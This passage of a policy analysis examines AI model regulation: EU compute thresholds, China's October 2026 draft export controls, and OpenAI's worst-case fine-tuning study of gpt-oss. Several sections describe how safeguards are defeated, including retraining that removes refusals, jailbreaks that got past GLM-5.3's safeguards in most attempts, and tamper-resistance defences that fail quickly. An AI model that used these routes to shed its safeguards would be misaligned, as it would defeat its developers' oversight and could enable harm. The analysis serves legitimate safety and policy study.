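In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explained that it expected the threshold to single out the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were making at the time. It estimated that training one cost tens of millions of euros.

Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. Soder and Prović counted about 33 that July and contrasted this with the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters had in mind. The gap is smaller than it looks because one provider can have several models.

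A more recent figure is less useful. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a compliance newsletter, repeats an Epoch AI count of "more than 30" for May 2026. That would mean almost no growth in a year, but the newsletter's own headline reports that the number more than doubled. Given this inconsistency, the count is best read as a minimum.

Kumar and Manning also forecast the numbers. They assumed that the computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release, and that large and small models would split that share in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

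| Models released by the end of 2028 | Median forecast | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These counts cover models worldwide, and fewer will fall under the Act, because some will never reach the European market and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. However, the underlying database lists only notable models, so the counts miss some. The forecast is also based on past spending patterns, but its main finding, that a fixed threshold will catch more models every year, holds as long as training runs keep growing.

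This growth is hard to reconcile with the Act's own definition, which refers to "the most advanced models". That standard is relative, and the Commission accepts that it will rise, but the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. The developer of an average model from 2028 could argue with good reason that it is no longer among the most advanced, and the AI Office would have to examine each such claim. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. Under such a rule, though, a company could not be sure whether its model was covered until it knew how much compute its rivals had used.

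The Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without new legislation. The Commission had not done so by July 27, 2026, the date of the consolidated text in its *Article 51*, which includes that month's amendments to the Act. In September Slaughter and May urged the Commission to consider other criteria with some urgency, warning that the present test could be both too wide and too narrow. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption and, on Kumar and Manning's median forecast, roughly halve the number of models above it by the end of 2028.

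## China's draft export rules of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China proposed requiring licences to export its largest and most capable AI models. The draft uses the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP from the 2023 American order, and adds a parameter limit and a ranking test. It exempts models whose weights are already public. Chinese companies could still publish the weights of new models, under a licence that officials promise to grant almost automatically. A separate requirement to register exports took effect the same day.

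### What is proposed and what is in force

Both measures are in Announcement No. 48, which China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) issued with the science ministry. It would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies could not export the 14 prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the 26 restricted ones.

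The public could comment on the draft until November 15. The announcement sets no date for the final version, so the ministries can now issue it at any time.

The registration requirement took effect on October 16, before the comments on the draft were in, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register on a ministry website before it exports any technology in the draft, and exports that had begun but were not complete also count. The requirement applies if a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. On the form, the company must give the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the intended use of the technology and the value of the deal.

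Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement mentions no approval or waiting period, so for now the developer of a very large model only has to file a form, whereas under the draft catalogue the developer would need a licence.

Neither measure makes AI models dual-use goods in Chinese law. The announcement is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology, as was the previous revision, the Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement on the Adjustment of the Catalogue* (2025). China controls dual-use items under its Export Control Law of 2020, which has a separate list. The reasons for the two sets of controls overlap, though. In CCTV News' (央视新闻) *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson justified the AI entries partly by the danger of attacks on defence systems and critical infrastructure.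 One of the proposed bans covers technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code.

### Three tests for large models

The draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests, according to Rong's article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026).

| Test | Limit | When a developer knows the result | What can change the result |
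|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP or more | Before training | More training |
| Parameters | 2 trillion or more | Before training | A different design |
| Capability | Among the top ten in the world | After testing | A competitor's new model |

The first two tests can easily give different results for the same model, because training compute depends on active parameters, while published model sizes normally count total parameters. The table below shows three invented models, each trained on 40 trillion tokens, assuming that the draft counts total parameters.

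| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute | Restricted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large mixture of experts | 2.5 trillion | 50 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters |
| Dense model | 500 billion | 500 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Compute |
| Smaller mixture of experts | 1.5 trillion | 50 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Neither |

The dense model took ten times as much compute to train as the large mixture-of-experts model but has a fifth of its parameters. The two mixture-of-experts models took the same compute to train and do the same amount of arithmetic per token, but the draft would restrict the smaller one only if it ranked in the top ten, while the larger one would be restricted regardless.

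A model trained on 40 trillion tokens reaches 10^26 FLOP at about 417 billion active parameters. A model with 2 trillion total parameters would therefore have to use about a fifth of them for each token to meet both tests. DeepSeek-V3 used less than 6 per cent. As models with a similar share of active parameters get larger, they reach the parameter limit long before the compute threshold.

Quite possibly, no Chinese model released so far has reached 10^26 FLOP. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need more than 330 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, over twenty times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The Chinese models that Rong discusses all meet one of the other two tests. The compute threshold may therefore matter little at first and more as Chinese companies obtain more chips.

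A parameter limit is easy to enforce because anyone who has the weights can count them, but it is a poor measure of capability. A developer could stay under the limit at 1.9 trillion parameters and train for twice as long, which would probably produce a better model. It could also exceed the limit by adding experts to the model that contribute little. The limit mostly covers the models that the fewest people can run at home.

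### A ranking that depends on competitors

The ranking test fills part of this gap, since it can restrict a model that is both small and cheap to train. But a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will meet the test. Suppose a Chinese company finishes a model that would rank ninth in the world. If competitors release four better ones over the next two months, the unchanged model falls to thirteenth and no longer meets the test. The company's need for a licence could therefore change while it is negotiating with a foreign customer.

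Whether a model needs a licence could also depend on which benchmark officials use, because a model can be among the best at mathematics and well outside the top ten at writing software. A company that wants to avoid a licence therefore has an interest in which scores they choose. If each version of a model counts separately, one company could take several places in the ranking by releasing a model in four sizes.

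A ranking has one advantage over a fixed threshold because it never restricts more than ten models at once. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more models every year, and so will China's limits on compute and parameters unless the ministries raise them. In the answers on CCTV News, the spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, but gave no timetable.

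The American rule of January 2025 also tied its controls to other companies' progress, since a stronger open model raised the threshold for closed ones. Under China's ranking test, any better model, open or closed, can push an older one out of the restricted group. The older model still stays restricted if it has 2 trillion parameters or took 10^26 FLOP to train.

Rong applies the tests to four Chinese models. The business news site Caixin gives the same parameter limit in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

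| Model | Developer | Test it meets | Weights | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Parameters | Open version available | None on the open version |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Parameters | Open version available | None on the open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | Parameters | Closed | Licence needed to transfer it abroad |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Ranking | Public | None |

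DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, a fifth below the limit, so only its place in the top ten would bring it under the rules. But DeepSeek has already published the full weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, which exempts the model. The rules would therefore apply only to the closed model of the four. The American rule would have had roughly the same result.

### Training data and agents

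The draft also prohibits the export of models of any size that a developer trained on China's "core data" and then offers as a service, and restricts the export of those trained on "important data". Both terms come from the Data Security Law of 2021. Core data concerns national security, the main supports of the economy and major public interests. Important data is a wider category that ministries and regions define in their own lists.

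The draft rules could cover models too small for any compute threshold to catch. If a power company trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sensitive records of the national grid, the model could be subject to a ban, even though it would run on a good laptop. The concern is reasonable, because a model can memorise parts of its training text and a determined user can sometimes extract them. But the rules would be hard to enforce, because officials can check a model's parameter count from the file but can't read a list of its training data from the weights, so they would depend on the developer's records.

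For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, the draft uses measures of performance. Rong lists three, any one of which is enough:

- The agent can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in dividing it up and 90 per cent success on the steps.
- At least 60 agents can work together, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent and agreeing at least 85 per cent of the time.
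- The agent can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90 per cent accuracy, and succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time when it combines three or more.

These figures are less precise than they look, because an agent's success rate depends on the tasks the tester picks. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of hotel bookings may have a very different success rate at repairing software. Purpose also matters, because an agent that meets a high performance standard moves from the restricted to the prohibited list if its developer built it mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

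### Services and transfers

The ministry considers restricted technology exported when it moves out of China. Hosted access does not count, because the weights do not move. The table shows how the draft treats the main ways of taking a restricted model abroad, based on the spokesperson's answers.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through an API, a website or an app | Not an export of the model |
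| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |
| Installs the model in its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the rules |

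ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the same distinction between using a service and receiving the technology behind it. In practice, providing the service can require exporting the technology. A company that wants to respond quickly to European customers may prefer to run its model in Frankfurt, and it would then need a licence to move the weights out of China, though not to provide the service.

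Lightweight versions on users' devices are a stranger case, because their weights do leave China. The ministry presumably thinks a version small enough for a phone reveals little. That may be true today, but a small model can learn a good deal from the outputs of a large one. Neither the draft nor the European rules on teacher models take this into account.

Little would change for companies that sell hosted access. The rules would burden Chinese firms whose foreign customers want a private copy of the model, such as banks and governments that will not send their data to someone else's computers. These customers can download and install a model whose weights are already public, but they would have to wait for the licence to get a closed model like ERNIE 5.0.

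### How the draft treats open release

The announcement excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. This resembles the exemption for published material in American law, but the spokesperson also said that open-sourcing a restricted technology counts as an export, which adds a step before publication. Such an export qualifies for automatic licensing, which the ministry describes with a phrase that means roughly "report it and it can go".

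Unlike the American rule, the draft rules would require the developer of a restricted model to apply for a licence before the first upload, and would let it publish freely once it had one. The delay might be very short, but the government would learn of each large release in time to stop it.

How much the licence requirement matters depends on whether officials ever refuse. If every applicant receives a licence automatically, the requirement is close to a notification duty, and complying would probably take a large laboratory's lawyer a few hours. But the ministry said only that the process would "basically" work this way. Officials could slow it through administrative practice for a model that worried them, without changing the thresholds. A company planning a release therefore has good reason to care that permission is usual but not guaranteed.

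Automatic licensing presumably does not apply to technology on the prohibited list, which cannot be licensed at all. A developer could not lawfully publish a previously unreleased model trained on core data, though the wording of the exclusion suggests that the rules would not cover copies already in circulation. If automatic licensing covers all restricted AI technology, a model trained on important data might need a full review before a company could install it on one foreign server, but almost no review before the company published it worldwide. The ministries may well remove this inconsistency in the final version.

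It is also unclear how the rules would treat derivative models, which the spokesperson did not address. Suppose a Chinese firm fine-tunes the open version of Kimi K3, keeps the new weights private and wants to install them at a bank in Dubai. The American rule allowed a set amount of extra compute in such cases. If China treats every private derivative of a restricted model as restricted, small firms that have never trained a large model could need licences too.

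### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

On October 22, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published one of the first reports of how the rules work in practice. It wrote in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had completed registration and gone on to open-source their technology and license it abroad.

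Several headlines presented this as an approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) translates the post as saying that the companies "obtained" rights. A closer translation is that they completed the releases after registering. The catalogue was still a draft, so no licence could have been granted under it. ChinaTechNews also points out that foreign users could access DeepSeek's models long before October.

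The evidence is weak because it comes from one account with an interest in calming the industry, neither company immediately replied to Reuters, and it is unclear which models they registered. If the post is accurate, it settles whether open-source release requires registration. The announcement's list of cases that require it includes licensing for use abroad but not open-source release, yet the two companies apparently registered before publishing. They must also have filled in the fields for recipient and country, which suit a sale to one customer but make little sense for a file that anyone can download.

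Six days is fast, but it is weak evidence about future licences. Registration only requires a company to supply information, and these were well-known companies that registered in the first week of a policy the government wanted to present as harmless. A less prominent laboratory that applies next year may be treated differently. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian they were now mainly waiting for clearer operating guidance.

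### Competing explanations of Beijing's aim

The ministry says that the revision is routine and not directed at any country, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* repeats this position. It is somewhat credible, as the ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. Analysts in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, add that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports it as well, so it has more to protect. However, the registration duty began before anyone outside the consultations could comment, which is surprising for a routine update.

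Foreign coverage has focused more on the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as the latest step to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. Yuyuan Tantian also compares the two countries' rules, in China's favour, saying that American rules sort countries by how much Washington trusts them, while China's are based on the technology and its use. That description of the draft is mostly fair, but destination would also matter, because the ministry promises easier treatment for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed.

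Rong offers a more specific explanation. In 2025 Manus, a start-up that had developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. That December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August Manus said the deal was off. The authorities had to act after the sale was public. If the registration duty were in force, a company in the same position would have to report the transfer beforehand.

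The text supports this explanation better than the others. The announcement spells out three cases for registration: a transfer of ownership, a licence for use abroad and a change of control. Manus's sale involved at least a change of control. The lenient treatment of hosted services and open release also fits, since neither gives a foreign company ownership of a Chinese one.

Safety concerns explain some of the entries, particularly the ban on AI tools for writing malicious code, but they explain the three tests for large models less well. The ministry warned that dangerous technology could reach non-state groups, yet such a group could download any restricted model that a developer had published under an automatic licence. Under the draft, officials would examine a sale to a known foreign bank more closely than an open release, which is the opposite of what one would expect if misuse were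 the main concern.

On the day of the announcement, Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*, asked whether it meant the end of large Chinese open-source models, a worrying prospect for countries that build on them. The draft does not require that, and the ministry listed support for open-source development among its aims. *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, makes the more modest and more plausible forecast that Chinese firms abroad will face more clearly defined restrictions. But Chinese laboratories have so far been able to publish their best models whenever they wished. If the ministries adopt the draft as written, laboratories will need a licence first, and Beijing could end the open release of their best models by no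 longer granting licences.

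## OpenAI's gpt-oss release: testing what a model can do instead of counting compute

China's draft would restrict any model that ranks among the ten most capable in the world, but it does not specify which tests would decide the ranking. OpenAI had to settle a similar question before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, measured the result, and used the measurements to help decide whether to publish.

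### Making the model as dangerous as possible

Developers of earlier open models usually reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this tests the wrong version, because an attacker can retrain the model first. They took a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, with no real loss of general ability. They then tried to make it better at biology and hacking through reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever led to a good score.

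OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on chips, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed for an H100, a million dollars buys about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold. An attacker could therefore fine-tune gpt-oss for harmful use with too little compute to reach any general threshold.

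The researchers compared the results with the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already classified its closed model o3 as below High, so if the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it would be below High too. This holds only if OpenAI had classified o3 correctly, and o3 was a close case, having passed the expert standard on three of four biology tests.

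### Results in biology and hacking

For biology, the team trained the model on public and private data and had it practice using a web browser. It also built a set of laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors, because the model trailed human experts most at finding such errors. Four internal tests then covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in written procedures, failed experiments and long answers about biological threats. In one test, 12 biologists with doctorates answered the same 52 questions as the models, and the score to beat was the experts' 80th percentile.

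For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 exercises from security competitions, then tested it on harder ones meant for professionals and in five simulated computer networks. The extra training made hardly any difference, and the small gain on the professional exercises was within the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or abandoning a good approach too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three quarters of them.

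| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | One point ahead on one internal test, behind on the other three | Level or behind |
| Other open models | Ahead overall, clearly so on one test | No comparison |
| Human experts | Still behind at finding errors in procedures | No measured standard |

In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run four more biology tests. On these, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1-0528.

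Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss hostile training, but not the open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba that they compared it with. They therefore understated how dangerous those models could become and probably overstated the danger gpt-oss added, which is an error on the side of caution. The comparison with o3 could err the other way, because any failure to bring out gpt-oss's full ability would have made the release look safer than it was.

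### The outside review and the decision to publish

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before release. OpenAI accepted only proposals that could be carried out within 14 business days and would improve the tests or bring out more of the model's ability. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. The only urgent recommendation left unresolved was to set clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology internally, but it did not reveal them or the reasoning behind them. METR's non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR says its conclusions did not change, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft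 of the study.

This is a serious gap if regulators are to use the study as a model. A company can decide by what OpenAI calls a "holistic process", but an official who refuses a licence must be able to tell the applicant which threshold the model crossed, and should preferably have set out that threshold before the test.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the company's reasons for releasing the models. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High capability level in biology or hacking. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly so.

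The second question is a form of the marginal-risk test that NTIA used, and it can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose every new open model scores three points above the previous best, which each developer can reasonably call a small step. After ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher, but nobody has decided whether a 30-point increase is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

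### What the study could not show

The study established a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, although its title suggests something closer to an upper bound. Its training sets were small, the software around the model was basic, and the researchers did not try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, so a score on questions about laboratory errors, whether high or low, does not establish whether a novice could do the work.

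OpenAI's testing did not cover some routes to harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate purposes and publishes the result, which other people then misuse. The start-up could have more money and better data than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

Further testing would reduce these doubts but not remove them. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canada's parliament that present tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic admitted that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could at least keep monitoring how people used that model.

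The remaining uncertainty matters less for gpt-oss itself than it did, because stronger open models have since appeared and an attacker today would have little reason to start with gpt-oss.

### Where training compute misleads

Counting compute often gives the wrong answer, for four reasons. It still looks attractive because judging a model by its abilities is difficult.

Training methods improve, so a given ability takes less compute each year. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates each open model by the first public closed model to reach the same score on a general index. Llama 3.1 405B matched a closed model from May 2024. DeepSeek-R1 matched one from September 2024, although the main training run of DeepSeek-V3, on which it builds, took less than a tenth of Llama's compute. The European threshold falls between the two, so it covers Llama but misses the stronger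 DeepSeek-R1. The need for expensive hardware doesn't restrict access for long either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the best available performance within a year.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is a more recent case. noze's *GLM-5.3* quotes the company's statement that it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training after the long first run. Regulators who count total compute would register the extra training but could not tell from the figure that the model had become much better at hacking.

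Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher", is even harder to cover with a compute threshold. The European rules can miss a capable student because they leave out the teacher's training compute. The American rule of 2025 sometimes included that compute, so it could treat a small student of a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a very large model even if the student had learned very little. A developer that distils a competitor's model through its hosted service also has no way to know the teacher's compute, and will not disclose that it used a teacher if doing so broke the competitor's terms.

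Distillation may also pass on some abilities better than others. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly at building cyberattacks. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible because a student model can learn only from the answers its teacher gives, and hosted services block many requests about hacking. If the hypothesis is right, even a perfect count of the compute used to train the teacher would be a bad guide to what the student can do.

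Small specialised models are a simpler problem. The American order of 2023 gave models trained on biological sequences a compute threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. This works for fields that officials think of in advance. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions open models from Cisco that search code for security flaws, but no rule described so far sets a separate compute threshold for those.

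Finally, users can improve results by using more compute when they run a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt at attacking a simulated company network. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 10^19 FLOP to process that many tokens, a millionth of the European training threshold. The benefit varies by task. For example, asking gpt-oss the same biology questions many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its score. Users decide how much compute to use after release, so a developer cannot report it beforehand.

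### What compute is still good for

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide on restrictions. Developers also know before training how much compute they will use, whereas nobody could have run OpenAI's study before gpt-oss existed.

This works well for models above the threshold but does nothing for those below it, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model once its weights are published. There is a case for a lower threshold for developers who intend to publish weights, as long as crossing it triggers only a modest set of tests. Regulators should also require new tests after major further training. Without that requirement, they would have examined GLM-5.2 but not GLM-5.3.

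A second reply is that officials can adjust the threshold, but the two usual reasons for doing so conflict. Officials might raise it because growing training runs push more ordinary models over a fixed threshold, or lower it because better methods reduce the compute needed for the same dangerous ability. Suppose methods become twice as efficient every year. A model with an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would need only 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026, and a government that had raised its threshold to keep the list short would miss that model by a wider margin. To know which way to adjust, officials first have to decide whether they want to find the largest models or the dangerous ones.

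Combining measures avoids some of this. The European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold, and China's draft adds a ranking. The main candidates have different faults:

| Threshold based on | When the developer knows | Main weakness | Use for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Misses better methods, distillation and compute spent at use | Can trigger tests before release |
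| Cost | Roughly, before training | Depends on accounting, and a fixed sum buys more each year | Can trigger tests before release |
| Capability | After training | Depends on the tests and on the tester's effort | Can decide on release, if it covers retrained versions |
| Reach | After release | Measures popularity | Comes too late |

A cost threshold spares small developers but loosens over time. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years, a $70 million limit that covers 10^26 FLOP today will cover 2 × 10^26 in about two years, while better methods also make each operation more productive.

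Reach, meaning the number of users, makes sense for a hosted service that can count its customers, but it barely works for open weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. That figure is a poor measure of users because one company may account for thousands of downloads, while copies that people pass to each other aren't counted. It also becomes high enough to matter only after the weights are published, when it is too late to decide whether to release them.

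Capability is the measure closest to what regulators care about, but it gives a developer that wants a low score a reason to test lazily. Seven of METR's 17 recommendations to OpenAI were about getting the model to show more of its ability, even though OpenAI had volunteered for the exercise. A legal capability threshold would need outside testers, or at least rules on how thorough the testing must be. Compute remains useful for deciding which developers have to go through that testing.

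### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models determines how much warning a government gets. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, an open one will probably have it some months later, and officials have until then to prepare.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI used fewer of these long tests and considers them weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best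 performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. However, nobody defends the simulated networks, so the tests may overstate what the models could do against a defended one.

That month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 tasks on exploiting known flaws in browser software, it never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 tasks.

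Other estimates differ by a few months. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model from February 2026 in hacking and to one from December 2025 in overall ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a combined index from the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) has the latest hacking result and used three new simulated networks with better security.

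| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

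CAISI found that open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general capability, but Epoch AI's two figures suggest the opposite, so it is unclear where they lag more. The lag also depends on the country of origin. Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. All of these comparisons use public closed models, and companies may have had better private ones for some time.

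AISI's December result is more worrying than the roughly steady lag suggests, because the closed models of spring 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and open models have now followed. A lag of a few months also leaves little time to regulate. The American reporting rule proposed in September 2024 was still not final four months later, when the order behind it was revoked.

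A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have given no extra time if all the Chinese models in these tests fell below it, as seems likely.

### Uneven testing before release

Few open-weight developers test their models as OpenAI did. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of the ten open model families most downloaded in 2025, as of October. Six mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss documents described tests of what the model could do after hostile retraining. None mentioned a staged release or training meant to make the model resist such changes. Some developers may have done this work without publishing it, but a downloader or regulator could not tell.

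Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found the same unevenness in company policies. Meta released a new series of open models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral had a framework only for moderating user input. They point out that one company can release, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. They propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be. The principle is reasonable, but if Krueger is right about the limits of testing, it requires more evidence of safety than OpenAI's study could provide.

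Practice has changed a little since then. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks of further tests and safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay does not seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, which is a reason for some caution. But the British and American institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in their tests.

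### Safeguards meant to survive further training

OpenAI removed its own model's refusals with a little extra training, so better refusals would not solve this. Researchers have therefore looked for tamper-resistant safeguards, which remain when someone retrains the model.

Defences against retraining have performed poorly so far. Retraining adjusts a model's weights in small steps, and Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training fails within dozens of them. When researchers attack special defences invented by others, the best hold for several hundred steps, though the inventors often claim that their defences survive thousands of training examples. The stronger defences also tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence ten times better than today's would hardly slow down an attacker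 with the budget OpenAI imagined.

The defences are hard to compare because each research team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of nine attacks and runs them on 21 open models.

Filtering the training data looked more promising. A model that was never trained on a dangerous subject has no knowledge of it to suppress, so an attacker would have to teach it from the beginning. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering out texts related to biological threats used less than 1 per cent of the model's training compute, and the resulting model resisted thousands of steps of retraining. But the filter discarded many harmless documents, and the model could still answer dangerous questions when a user supplied a relevant textbook or paper. Filtering also did not visibly help gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount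 of some biological data, yet the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* cast doubt on the successful experiment too. How quickly a model learns depends partly on how its weights represent what it does, so two models that give the same answers can respond very differently to retraining. By changing only that representation, the researchers were able, with little effort, to give the unfiltered model the same apparent resistance as the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own. If they are right, the slow recovery in the earlier experiment was weak evidence that the knowledge was missing, and a developer that filters its data still has to test the model as OpenAI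 did, after training away its safeguards.

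## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

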